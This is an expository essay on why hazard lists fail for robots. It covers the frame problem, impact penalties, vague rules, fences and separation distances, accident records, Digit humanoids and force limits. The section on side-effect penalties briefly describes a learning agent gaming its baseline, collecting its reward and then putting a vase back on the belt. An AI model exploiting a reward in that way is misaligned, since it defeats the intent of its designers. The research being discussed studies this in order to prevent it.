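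*Cognitive Wheels* (Dennett, 1984) quotes McCarthy's story about a man asked how six people can cross a river in a boat that seats two. The man suggests walking half a mile to a bridge. When McCarthy rules out bridges, the man suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. McCarthy gives up and tells him the solution, and the man objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. The puzzle excludes none of this, but most people know to ignore it.

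Safety rules need qualifications whether they permit an action or prohibit it. A rule that lets the robot hand someone a mug needs conditions, such as that the mug is not cracked or too hot and that the person is awake and has a free hand. The burner rule is a prohibition, and it needs an exception for cooking because food and oil can burn. The designer can exempt food in a pan, but then has to deal with a pan that already contains too much oil or has a plastic lid.

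People avoid listing every exception to a rule by adding "other things being equal". Dennett remarks that the phrase is useful because the speaker does not have to say which other things must be equal, or what counts as equal. A controller that checks explicit conditions can't use the phrase this way, because a programmer has to specify what to check.

McCarthy's own answer was circumscription, a form of reasoning in which a program provisionally assumes that the facts it has are all the relevant ones, and withdraws its conclusion if a new fact contradicts it. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy (1980) describes these conclusions as conjectures and suggests that a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on them. This lets a program act without an endless list of conditions. But a robot's conclusion that no hazard applies is then also a conjecture, and the robot may discover that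 it was wrong only after an accident.

A hazard rule needs exceptions for cases where refusing is dangerous, as when the robot already holds a pan of hot oil and has to put it somewhere. A designer can argue that the rule does not need other exceptions, because an unnecessary refusal usually does little harm, as with the microwave door that stops for any object.

### Side effects and the frame problem

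The qualification problem concerns the conditions under which a rule holds. The frame problem, which McCarthy named with Patrick Hayes, concerns what an action changes and what it leaves alone. Early planning programs worked out the results of an action by logical deduction. To conclude that a blue cup is still blue after the robot moves it, such a program needs a statement, called a frame axiom, that moving an object does not change its colour. It needs similar statements for lifting the cup, handing it over and so on. With p properties and a types of action, the programmer has to deal with about

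p × a

statements, so 500 properties and 40 types of action would require 20,000, nearly all of them trivial.

Dennett notes that an early version of Shakey, a robot at the research institute SRI, could get by with an exhaustive set of frame axioms because its world was simple and sterile. A hazard list can work in a fenced warehouse aisle for much the same reason.

Programmers tried to keep the number of axioms from growing out of control by letting the program assume that an action changes only what its definition mentions. Dennett uses a story about three robots to show what can go wrong. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but does not work out that the bomb will come along, and the bomb destroys the robot.

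The designers build a second robot, R1D1, that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 proves that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their third robot, R2D1, has a method for separating relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, and is still doing so when the bomb goes off.

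R1 makes the same kind of mistake as in the lamp and pitcher examples. The robot knows each object and can perform the action, but it misses a physical connection that makes the action affect more than intended. R1D1 shows that "consider every side effect" is not a usable instruction, because there are too many side effects and almost none of them matter.

How much of this still applies to current robots is debatable. Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), a blog post about work by Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars, agrees with them that the original problem arose in systems that could draw conclusions only by formal logic, an approach few people would now expect to succeed. A vision-language model does not prove theorems about the colour of the walls, and it would probably mention the bomb if shown a photograph of the wagon.

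The broader problem remains. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how a system can be sensitive to context-dependent relevance. A model that usually notices the relevant fact has some of this sensitivity, but a safety engineer wants a rule to be more reliable than that. The model's ability doesn't help someone writing a list unless the robot uses it while working, because the writer has to decide what will be relevant before seeing the room.

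Dennett also describes programs that relied on stereotyped scenarios, such as the normal course of a visit to a restaurant. They did well when events followed the stereotype and badly otherwise. After each failure, a designer could add a provision for that case, which Dennett calls a wager on the likelihood of patterns in future events. Updating a hazard list after an incident is the same wager. The update helps when later work resembles earlier work, which is less certain in a home than in a warehouse.

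### The attempt to penalise every side effect

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues proposed replacing the list with one general rule. They considered a cleaning robot that learns by reinforcement learning, meaning that it tries to maximise a numerical reward set by the designer. If the designer rewards it only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer can subtract points for knocking it over, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and "it may not be feasible to identify and penalize every possible disruption." A footnote connects this difficulty to the frame problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments for learning agents, called the explicit listing of such constraints "labor-intensive and brittle".

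Amodei and colleagues observed that harmful side effects are often similar across very different jobs. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. A general penalty on changing the environment might therefore keep a robot from damaging vases, sockets and walls even if none of them is listed.

The simplest version measures how far the room has moved from its starting state, but this would also make the robot resist changes made by people or by the normal course of events. A better version compares the room with what it would have been like if the robot had done nothing. But Amodei and colleagues pointed out that it can be dangerous for a robot to suddenly do nothing while carrying a heavy box. The measurement also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan could count as either a constant state or constant change.

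Researchers developed the idea over the next few years. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most of the proposals in one form:

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, b)

Here sₜ is the state at time t and R_spec is the reward the designer wrote for the task. The baseline b is the state that a safe default policy, usually doing nothing, would have produced. The function d measures how far the actual state is from b, and λ sets how heavily that deviation counts. One version of d measures how many states the agent can no longer reach, which penalises irreversible acts such as breaking a vase. Another measures how much the agent's actions have changed its ability to achieve a range of other goals.

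*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a test based on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and describes a penalty on irreversible actions as promising on toy problems. Lindner and colleagues also called the early results promising, but found the main difficulties still unresolved in 2021.

One difficulty is choosing the baseline against which a robot's side effects are penalized. Suppose the robot's task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, the robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because that brings the world closer to the baseline. Researchers fixed this by restarting the baseline at every step. But if the robot then opens the front door to go shopping, and wind could knock over a vase inside, it takes the whole penalty when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. Lindner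 and colleagues concluded that neither baseline distinguishes the effects people want the robot to undo from those they don't.

The other difficulty, which matters more for hazard lists, is that the penalty depends on the size of a change, and size is a poor guide to harm. Moving a medicine bottle thirty centimetres, to where a baby can reach it, changes a kitchen far less than cooking dinner does, but is more dangerous. Lindner and colleagues argued that the available measures still needed some specification of which effects are good, bad or neutral, a specification designers had hoped to avoid writing.

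Conscious Entities, in a commentary on the 2016 proposals, suggests a more modest solution, which is to lower expectations, give the office robot a much more limited and stereotyped job, and stop asking for one that can switch between jobs without adjustment. Otherwise, the commentary argues, a robot needs a human level of understanding to know how people want their office in every circumstance. Limiting the job is good advice for many products, and Tsai and colleagues also mention narrower deployment as an option. But it makes the setting less open, so it is compatible with the view that open settings defeat any list.

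### Words with unclear edges

Even a rule that everybody supports can leave doubt about what it covers. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, gives the example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argues that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. Logic cannot settle how to classify those cases, so somebody has to decide and take responsibility for the decision.

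The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this feature of language open texture. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* quotes his explanation that "we cannot foresee completely all possible conditions" in which people will use a term. Hart similarly notes that human invention and natural processes keep producing new variants of familiar things.

A household rule has borderline cases too. "Keep medicine out of children's reach" clearly applies to a bottle of painkillers and a two-year-old, but less clearly to vitamin sweets, medicated shampoo or a fifteen-year-old. "Reach" also depends on whether a chair is nearby and whether the child has learned to climb it.

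Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied to Hart with a harder case for rule-writers, in which some patriots want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, so the example challenges Hart's core as well as the penumbra. Fuller held that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without understanding its purpose.

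A robot could follow a clearly worded rule and still defeat the rule's purpose. Suppose a designer writes "never open the medicine cupboard while a child is in the room" to protect children, and a child in the room has an asthma attack while the inhaler is in the cupboard. The words "medicine cupboard", "child" and "room" are all clear, but following the rule would stop the robot from fetching the inhaler the child needs.

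Designers can make a word more precise by defining it. A robot might treat a person under 1.4 metres tall as a child, or look up each product in a list of medicines. Hart describes the problem with applying such definitions mechanically. A judge who defines a vehicle as anything used on land that can carry a person and propel itself would have to ban an electric toy car and admit bicycles. A height limit would likewise misclassify short adults and tall children. This is tolerable for many safety rules, because the designer can set the definition so that most errors are cautious ones. In the asthma case, however, a more cautious definition makes the outcome worse.

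A language model could also interpret a rule's words as each case comes up. Some judges have tried something similar. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to examine the word "landscaping" in an insurance dispute over whether it covered installing an in-ground trampoline. According to *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of research on how language models answer questions about language, the strongest models are less sensitive to how such questions are worded than smaller ones are, and their answers agree to some extent with people's judgments. They can still give an implausible answer when they have to say yes or no. That matters for robots, because a check before an action usually has to end in yes or no.

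*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tests two ways to reduce the room for different readings of a rule: instructing models to follow particular strategies of legal interpretation, and rewriting the rule step by step to make it less ambiguous. Both showed initial promise. Agreement is useful, but several models could read the cupboard rule the same way and all leave the inhaler where it is.

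Hart's purpose suggests a limit to the argument from vague words. Schauer explains that Hart was answering legal scholars who had studied difficult appeals and overestimated how uncertain law is in everyday life. Papers on robot safety also focus on striking examples, and most things a robot does in a kitchen probably fall well inside the settled meaning of its rules. But courts can take months to decide the unsettled cases in law, whereas a robot holding a pan may have only a second or two and may be alone with a child.

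### Lists of cases and general rules

The four arguments differ in strength. Rules for whole classes of cases can reduce the problem of large numbers of combinations. The arguments from context and from exceptions are stronger, because they concern facts whose relevance nobody has noticed yet, and adding analysts does not guarantee that someone will. New products and habits also add cases after the robot leaves the factory. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that no finite list of specific cases will be enough in an open setting. A partial list can still prevent many injuries, but estimating how much it would miss requires statistical evidence that these arguments do not provide.

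A small set of general rules might still work in open settings. "Do not spill hot liquid on anyone" already covers homes, cups and people that its author never saw. But a robot needs more knowledge than the rule contains to apply it. Dennett doubts that a small set of axioms could supply such knowledge, because vast numbers of everyday facts do not follow from one another. For example, nobody could deduce from a rule against injuring people that a whole blueberry is dangerous for a one-year-old. Dennett's objection applies to getting all this knowledge from the rules, but a robot might get it from another source, such as a trained model.

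Some general rules, such as stopping whenever anything comes within half a metre, need very little knowledge, so the vagueness of "medicine" and the number of household objects don't count against them. But a sudden stop can itself be dangerous, as in the spilled water example, and the half-metre rule does nothing about hazards such as peanuts.

Rules that rely on learned knowledge could cover the peanuts, but open settings pose the same problem for them as for a list. Sinha and colleagues want robots to learn much of what is dangerous, but they accept that no training process will cover every situation a robot may encounter.

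## The case for keeping robots and people apart

A robot arm cannot hit somebody who is out of its reach. Engineers who want to keep people and robots apart focus mostly on one rule, that the robot must not move while anyone is inside its bounded workspace. The rule applies whatever the gripper holds, and whether the robot repeats a fixed program or runs a trained model whose next movement nobody can predict.

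A fence can protect people from hazards that no engineer thought of. If the robot's arm snags a loose cable and whips it sideways, for example, the staff outside are still safe as long as the fence is beyond the cable's reach. The hazard analysis can then concentrate on how people could get in and what could get out.

The rule replaces more of the list in a warehouse than in a kitchen. Of the six warehouse hazards in the earlier table, it deals with four: the collision, the trapped hand, the falling bin and the restart during servicing. It does nothing about the electric shock, and leaking solvent can run under a fence. Of the six kitchen hazards, it deals with the arm striking someone and, if the rule also covers pets, the microwave door closing on the cat. The other four, which are the fire, the medicine, the gas from mixed cleaners and the peanuts, can hurt someone after the robot has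 stopped moving.

### Fences, gates and sensors

Factories ordinarily keep robots and people apart. In *Working Safely with Robot Workers*, Murashov, Hearl and Howard describe "guarded areas" that keep workers at a safe distance as the main approach to industrial robot safety. All three work at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research institute for workplace safety. They point out that most industrial robots do not sense their surroundings, so they will not detect a person approaching.

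The simplest guard is a fence, which has to be high enough that nobody can reach over it and far enough from the arm that nobody can reach through it. Its gate needs an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when somebody opens the gate. Closing the gate should not restart the robot, because a worker inside may have pulled it shut. Designers therefore add a separate reset button outside the fence, where the operator can see the whole area inside. If the arm takes a long time to stop, they can also fit a lock that holds the gate shut until the arm is still. Some gates release a key that the worker carries inside, and the robot cannot start until the key is back in place.

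Goods still have to get in and out, and in the warehouse, bins leave on a conveyor through an opening that a person could also crawl through. The designer can put a light curtain across it, but the curtain has to ignore bins, so extra sensors switch it off briefly when something with the shape and speed of a bin arrives. A light curtain also detects people only while they are crossing it. The beams are clear again once a worker is through, so the robot should restart only after a manual reset, which the robot in the reflector accident did not wait for.

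A laser scanner can detect people for as long as they stay in the area. It sweeps a beam around at about ankle height and calculates the distance to each object from the time the light takes to return. The designer draws zones on the floor plan, and the robot slows down when something enters the outer zone and stops when it enters the inner one. The scanner does not need to identify the object, so a dropped carton stops the robot just as a leg does, which delays the work but hurts nobody. Cameras can do a similar job from above. Murashov and colleagues describe SafetyEYE, a multi-camera system launched by Pilz in 2007, which slows a robot when a worker approaches and stops it if the two get too close.

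Maintenance requires a stronger safeguard, called lockout, because an interlock only stops the robot from moving and may leave its power connected. A fault, or a colleague at the control panel, could start it again. The worker switches off the power at its source and locks the switch off with a personal padlock, so that nobody else can turn it back on. The worker then releases any stored energy, such as hydraulic pressure or the weight of a raised arm, and tries to start the robot to check that the power is off.

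Some faults appear only while the robot is moving, so a technician cannot observe them when the robot is locked out. Murashov and colleagues summarise NIOSH's advice that nobody should enter the robot's area unless the robot is on hold, powered down or running at reduced speed. Technicians who work beside a slow-moving arm usually carry a control with an enabling switch, which stops the arm if they release the switch or clench it in alarm. NIOSH also recommends remote diagnostic equipment, which can make entry unnecessary.

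### Speed and separation monitoring

A fence can stand fairly close to a robot because it physically holds people back. A scanner does not, so the robot has to come to a halt before the person arrives. The designer needs to know how far away the person must be when the robot starts to react. This is the protective separation distance, S:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + A

- v_h is the speed at which the person approaches. Designers normally assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, if the system does not measure it.
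- T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until the robot begins to brake.
- T_s is the stopping time, from the start of braking until the robot is still.
- v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- B is the braking distance, which the robot covers during T_s.
- A stands for the allowances. They cover how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it, and the errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

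The person keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes, so v_h applies to both times. The robot moves at full speed only during the reaction, and B accounts for its movement while braking.

ISO published this calculation in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The published version handles speeds that change from moment to moment and lists the allowances as three separate terms. With constant speeds, it reduces to the formula above. ISO incorporated the specification's requirements into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the current standard for industrial robots.

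Suppose a person walks towards the warehouse robot at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm stops in another 0.5 seconds and covers 0.25 metres while braking, and the allowances come to 0.2 metres. Then

S = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.5) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.96 + 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 1.51 metres

The person's walking makes up almost two thirds of the distance, so a better brake helps mainly by giving the person less time to walk before the robot stops.

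The robot's speed matters a great deal too. An arm that stops from 1.0 m/s in half a second slows down by 2 m/s every second. If it brakes equally hard from other speeds, and everything else stays the same, the distances are:

| Robot speed | Stopping time | Braking distance | Separation distance S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.125 s | 0.02 m | 0.60 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.25 s | 0.06 m | 0.87 m |
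| 1.0 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.25 m | 1.51 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.0 s | 1.00 m | 3.16 m |

A robot can also use these figures in reverse, setting its speed by the distance to the nearest person. This arm may move at 2 m/s when that person is 3.5 metres away, but must slow to about 0.5 m/s by the time the person is one metre away. The half-metre stop distance used as an example in earlier sections would be too short for every speed in the table, and would suit this arm only at about 0.15 m/s.

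The result is only as accurate as its inputs. An allowance of 0.2 metres is small for a scanner at ankle height, because someone's hand can be well ahead of their feet. If the allowance has to cover an outstretched arm, say 0.85 metres, S rises to 2.16 metres. For a child running at 3 m/s, S would be 2.35 metres even with the smaller allowance. A designer can measure the robot's stopping time on the shop floor but has to assume how people will move, and that assumption is more reliable among trained warehouse staff than in a hallway with children.

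The formula also assumes a stopped robot is harmless. It has no term for a bin that flies out of the gripper when the arm brakes hard, or for the hot drink from the previous section, which spills because the robot stops.

### Who has died, and what they were doing

The first person known to have died in a robot accident in the United States was Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts that on 25 January 1979, Williams climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand because the automated inventory system had a problem. A one-ton transfer vehicle that was still active struck him from behind with its arm, and nobody found his body for half an hour.

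*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths involving robots in the national register of workplace deaths. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of them. In 32 of the 41, the robot hit the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. Theecords give the type of maintenance for 17 of them, and 12 of those workers were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

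Layne summarises several deaths that NIOSH and its state partners investigated in more detail. One worker was on top of a robot looking for maintenance tools when the moulding machine began its next cycle. Another was pulling debris off a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated. A third accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck the worker. In each case the robot still had power, and nobody had properly shut it down or locked it out.

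A death in March 2018 shows why troubleshooting is dangerous. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, which reproduces OSHA's account, a 63-year-old employee went into a robot cell to adjust a sensor. The employee then asked the operator to restart the equipment, because checking the adjustment required watching the robots run. The three robots went through two cycles without trouble. During the third, the employee stepped into the area of one robot, which came down and struck the employee's head.

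Other workers bypassed the guard. Posch describes the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan. Unhooking the safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over the fence and then accidentally activated the arm. His colleagues did not know how to switch the robot off.

In 1984 an operator in the United States crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal instead of using the interlocked gate, and the rear of the robot pinned the operator against a pole. This appears to be the "safety pole" accident in OSHA's manual. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, report that the operator had 15 years' experience and was considered by many to be among the most adept with the plant's two robots. The operator had finished a week-long robotics course three weeks earlier, according to Posch,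 and apparently thought the back of the robot was safe.

A longer list of hazards would probably not have saved any of these people. Everybody knew that a moving robot could crush someone, which is why the fence and the rail were there. These workers died because they had a reason to be near a robot that could still move. A list of reasons for entering would help the designer more than a longer list of ways an arm can injure someone. If a sensor needs cleaning every week, for instance, the designer can mount it where a worker can reach it from outside the fence.

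A register of deaths cannot include the accidents that fences prevented, so these deaths don't show that separation is a poor method. Only 10 of Layne's 41 descriptions mention a cell, cage or curtain, so some of the robots may have had no proper guarding. Layne also thinks the keyword search missed some deaths. Deaths stayed between seven and nine in each five- or six-year period, while worldwide robot installations rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 a year. That suggests the danger from each robot fell, although the death counts cover only the United States.

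### Injuries that a fence would not have stopped

Less serious injuries are far more common and more varied. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, of which 85% involved only medical treatment or at most a week off work. The number of claims fell by 51% over the twenty years. Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards and better technology may have contributed, but their data cannot separate the two effects.

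Contact with objects and equipment caused 58% of the claims. Overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, caused 21%. Slips, trips and falls caused 11% of the claims but accounted for 30% of the total cost. A rule against entering while the robot moves would prevent few of the claims in these last two groups, which total 336. In at least 202 claims, the robot had no power when the injury happened. A complete hazard list for the warehouse would have to include tripping over the base of a robot that is switched off.

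The Ohio claims do not show whether caged robots injure fewer people. Suresh and colleagues classified 14% of the claims as involving a caged robot and 31% as involving an uncaged one, but the other 55% lacked the information needed to classify them. Nobody counted how many robots in Ohio were caged either, so the injury rate for each group is unknown.

Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, studied 77 accidents that employers had reported to OSHA as severe between 2015 and 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while the 23 with mobile robots mainly caused leg and foot fractures. Sanders and colleagues conclude that guards and collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual hands and feet. A sensor that only detects whole people may respond too late when a worker stands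 outside the danger zone and reaches in.

### Digit and its plexiglass walls

Fences take up space and limit what a robot can do. Agility Robotics has tried to do without them for Digit, a two-legged robot that carries plastic bins in warehouses and factories. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes the safeguards it added over time. The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell over if the connection failed, which created a new hazard. The next version had an onboard safety controller and could come to a controlled stop before the power went off. Agility still did not consider this enough to guarantee people's safety, so every Digit it has deployed works inside a workcell, an area enclosed by physical barriers.

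Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, described the drawback of separation in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). He said nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If Diez meant feet, 150 workcells would close about 2,800 square metres of floor to people and need about 2.7 kilometres of wall. A robot in a workcell can move bins from one fixed point to another, but the walls also stop it from walking down an aisle to help at a different station.

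On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. The company calls this "cooperative safety", meaning that the robot shares a space with people while staying at a safe distance. People are therefore still separated from the robot, but by a distance that moves with it. Digit 5 uses sensors and AI to detect people nearby, and gives visible and audible signals when it is about to move. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reports that, depending on the situation, the robot is meant to avoid the person, stop or sit down. A separate onboard safety controller can intervene without a cloud connection.

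Digit 5 is not yet available to customers, so there is no record of how it behaves around workers during ordinary shifts. The 65,000 hours of operation that Agility reports come from robots behind barriers. In August, eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* gave December 2026 as the date for the first units, but by November the schedule had moved to early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year. The logistics company GXO plans to bring Digit to two more warehouses in early 2027, starting with Digit 4 and switching to Digit 5 later.

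A fence protects people without having to recognise them, but a robot that walks around among people has to tell them from objects. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility describes a humanoid and a person meeting in an aisle. The robot first has to recognise that it is facing a person and "not a stone pillar", and then switch off parts of itself. A fixed scanner can stop a robot for every object because the zones it monitors are normally empty. But a robot that walks around a warehouse passes racks and pillars all day and could hardly work if it stopped for each one. Its detector therefore has to recognise people even when they are crouching behind a bin or carrying a large box.

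The single rule still applies after this change, but it now depends on a trained model. Agility accepts that such a model can fail, and wants developers to measure how often this happens, identify the causes and keep checking the model after deployment. Detecting people is still a narrower problem than recognising every household hazard, because the detector only has to distinguish people from everything else. Engineers can test it on many thousands of images and tune it to err on the side of treating a pillar as a person.

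Stopping a robot whenever someone comes near also makes it less productive. Suppose 30 people an hour walk past the robot in a narrow aisle, and each stops it for ten seconds. The robot loses five minutes an hour, or about 8% of its working time, which gives a manager a reason to shorten the distance at which it stops. Murashov and colleagues describe a similar pressure in factories with fences, where shutting down one robot can hold up a whole assembly line and so discourage people from following the safest procedure.

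### Robots that can fall over

Stopping is a good response for an arm bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so it falls if it loses power. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, advised people in the 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. A few years earlier, he had been much too close to a Digit humanoid when it fell, and he told a reader in a reply that he had not gone near a walking one since.

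Brooks's reasons are mechanical. Most current humanoids are stiff and balance by using powerful motors to pump energy into their legs as soon as they begin to tip. If the robot recovers, its legs push that energy into the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it falls anyway, its legs swing freely with the energy still in them and can injure anyone they hit.

Size makes this worse. If an engineer multiplies every length of a robot by s, its mass grows by s³, and Brooks estimates that the energy needed to balance it grows at least as fast. A robot of twice the height needs eight times the energy, so people who have stood comfortably beside a half-size humanoid have learned little about a full-size one. The estimate may even be low for the fall itself. The energy that a falling body releases is

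E = m·g·h

where m is its mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height through which its centre of mass drops. Since h doubles as well, the larger robot falls with 2⁴ = 16 times the energy.

The separation formula has no term for falling. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and is about 1.81 metres tall, so if it toppled like a post, its head would land about 1.8 metres from its feet, farther than the 1.51 metres in the worked example. The robot could remove most of this danger by sitting down, but that probably takes longer than stopping an arm. If it took two seconds, plus the same 0.1-second reaction time, a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second would cover 1.6 × 2.1 = 3.36 metres before it finished. Brooks gives three metres as practical advice, without calculating it, but the figure is about right for a machine that needs a couple of seconds to become harmless.

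Brooks predicts that nobody will certify humanoids for areas with people in them until someone builds a much safer kind of walking robot. Digit 5 will test this prediction. In the comments on the essay, a reader who was evidently from Agility called 24 months a conservative estimate for getting the robot out of its workcell in an industrial setting. Brooks replied, "Please don't hold your breath". ISO is still drafting its standard for robots that have to balance. A wheeled robot with a low, heavy base avoids part of the problem because it stays upright when the power goes off, and Brooks expects many future "humanoids" to have wheels.

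### Homes and care

Separation already works in homes for machines that do one job inside a box. A microwave oven switches off when somebody opens the door, and a washing machine locks its door while the drum spins. Because both machines enclose the hazard and have interlocks, their manufacturers did not have to list everything a child might do near them. A company could build a robot that folds laundry or chops vegetables inside a cabinet with a similar interlock. Brooks makes the related point that a special-purpose machine could replace a humanoid if people were not going to share the space.

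A robot that moves around the home is harder to separate from people. The family could prevent many collisions by running it at night or while everyone is out, and by installing a sensor at the kitchen door that stops it when somebody comes in. But a toddler or a cat may wander in at any time, and a home has no supervisor to notice if somebody tapes over the sensor because it keeps stopping the robot while it does the dishes. Leaving the robot alone could also worsen the hazards that do not depend on anyone being nearby, since nobody would be there to see it put a tissue box on a lit burner.

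The kitchen may be too small for people and the robot to use at the same time. In a kitchen measuring 2.5 by 3 metres, a person standing in a corner is less than two metres from a robot in the middle. At 1.0 m/s, the robot needs a separation distance of 1.51 metres, so it could work only while everyone stayed close to the corners. At 0.25 m/s, it would need just 0.60 metres, which is feasible, but it would be slow and would still have to stop whenever someone reached past it for a cup. A humanoid walking in the middle would be less than three metres from every part of the room.

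The accident statistics offer little guidance on robots outside factories, because they mostly cover factories. In South Korea, 355 of the 369 accidents in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* happened in manufacturing. Agility chose to start in factories and warehouses because it could make and check assumptions about the people and spaces there. It expects to need much more advanced technology and much more evidence of safety before its robots work among the public or in homes.

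Personal care requires physical contact. Brooks lists tasks that a care worker does for an elderly person, such as helping them to stand, wash, use the toilet and get in and out of bed, and notes that people would also lean on the robot for support. The MIRAS walker from the section on hazard analysis has to bear part of a patient's weight as they stand up. With the reaction time and allowances from the worked example, the separation distance given by the formula never falls below 0.36 metres, however slowly the robot moves, so a robot that obeyed the formula could never touch anyone.

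Murashov and colleagues conclude that isolation can no longer be the main safety approach for professional service robots, including those in hospitals, because they often share a workspace with people. Isolation can still reduce how often robots and patients are close together. A hospital could let robots carry linen and meals through service corridors that patients do not use, and have a nurse carry them the last few metres. Agility lists the staff areas of hospitals among the places it hopes to enter before it deals with the public. Washing, lifting and dressing patients still require touch, so a designer has to decide how fast the robot may move and how hard it may press during contact.

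## The case for a few physical limits enforced around any controller

Where people and robots cannot be kept far enough apart, an engineer can limit the robot's speed, force and energy so that contact does no harm. The cause of the contact then matters much less. A slow, light arm that bumps into someone leaves them unhurt whether the robot was reaching for a cup, avoiding a toy or following an instruction nobody foresaw.

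Engineers who favour this approach also want to keep the limits out of the robot's main software. A small, separate program measures a few quantities and overrides any command that would exceed a limit. The main software can then be a vision-language-action model, because the separate program keeps even its worst command slow and gentle. These engineers claim that a few rules therefore give an acceptable response in situations that nobody listed.

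### How fast a robot may hit a hand or a chest

Power and force limiting is one of four ways ISO's standards let people and industrial robots share a workspace. Robohub's *Safety concerns for collaborative robots* (2014) lists the others as stopping while someone is in the area, speed and separation monitoring, and hand guiding, where a person leads the robot by holding it. Force limiting is the only one of the four that accounts for physical contact, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, explains that the force and pressure limits cover the tool and the workpiece as well as the arm.

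ISO/TS 15066 also sets limits for each part of the body, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 keeps them unchanged. To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the designer treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot, m_R, the other is the body part, m_H, and the spring is the person's flesh, with stiffness k. When the robot hits, the flesh compresses, the body part speeds up and the robot slows down. The force is greatest at the moment when both move at the same speed. By then the robot and the body part have together lost kinetic energy of

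½μv², where μ = 1 / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Here v is the robot's speed relative to the person before contact, and μ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. The compressed flesh stores this energy, which for a spring under force F is F²/(2k). Setting the two equal and solving for v gives

v = F / √(μk)

where F is now the largest force the body part may receive.

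Suppose an arm has moving parts of 16 kilograms and holds a gripper and object weighing 2 kilograms. ISO's approximation adds half the mass of the moving parts to the load, so the robot's effective mass, m_R, is 10 kilograms. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces a table that limits the force on a hand or a chest to 140 newtons. The hand has a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and counts as 0.6 kilograms, while the chest has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and counts as 40 kilograms.

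Hand: μ = 1 / (1/10 + 1/0.6) = 0.57 kg, so v = 140 / √(0.57 × 75,000) = 0.68 m/s

Chest: μ = 1 / (1/10 + 1/40) = 8 kg, so v = 140 / √(8 × 25,000) = 0.31 m/s

The force limit is the same for the hand and the chest, and the chest is softer, which on its own would allow a higher speed. But a free hand is so light that the robot knocks it aside, and only about 6% of the robot's kinetic energy goes into compressing it. The chest hardly moves, so it absorbs about 80%.

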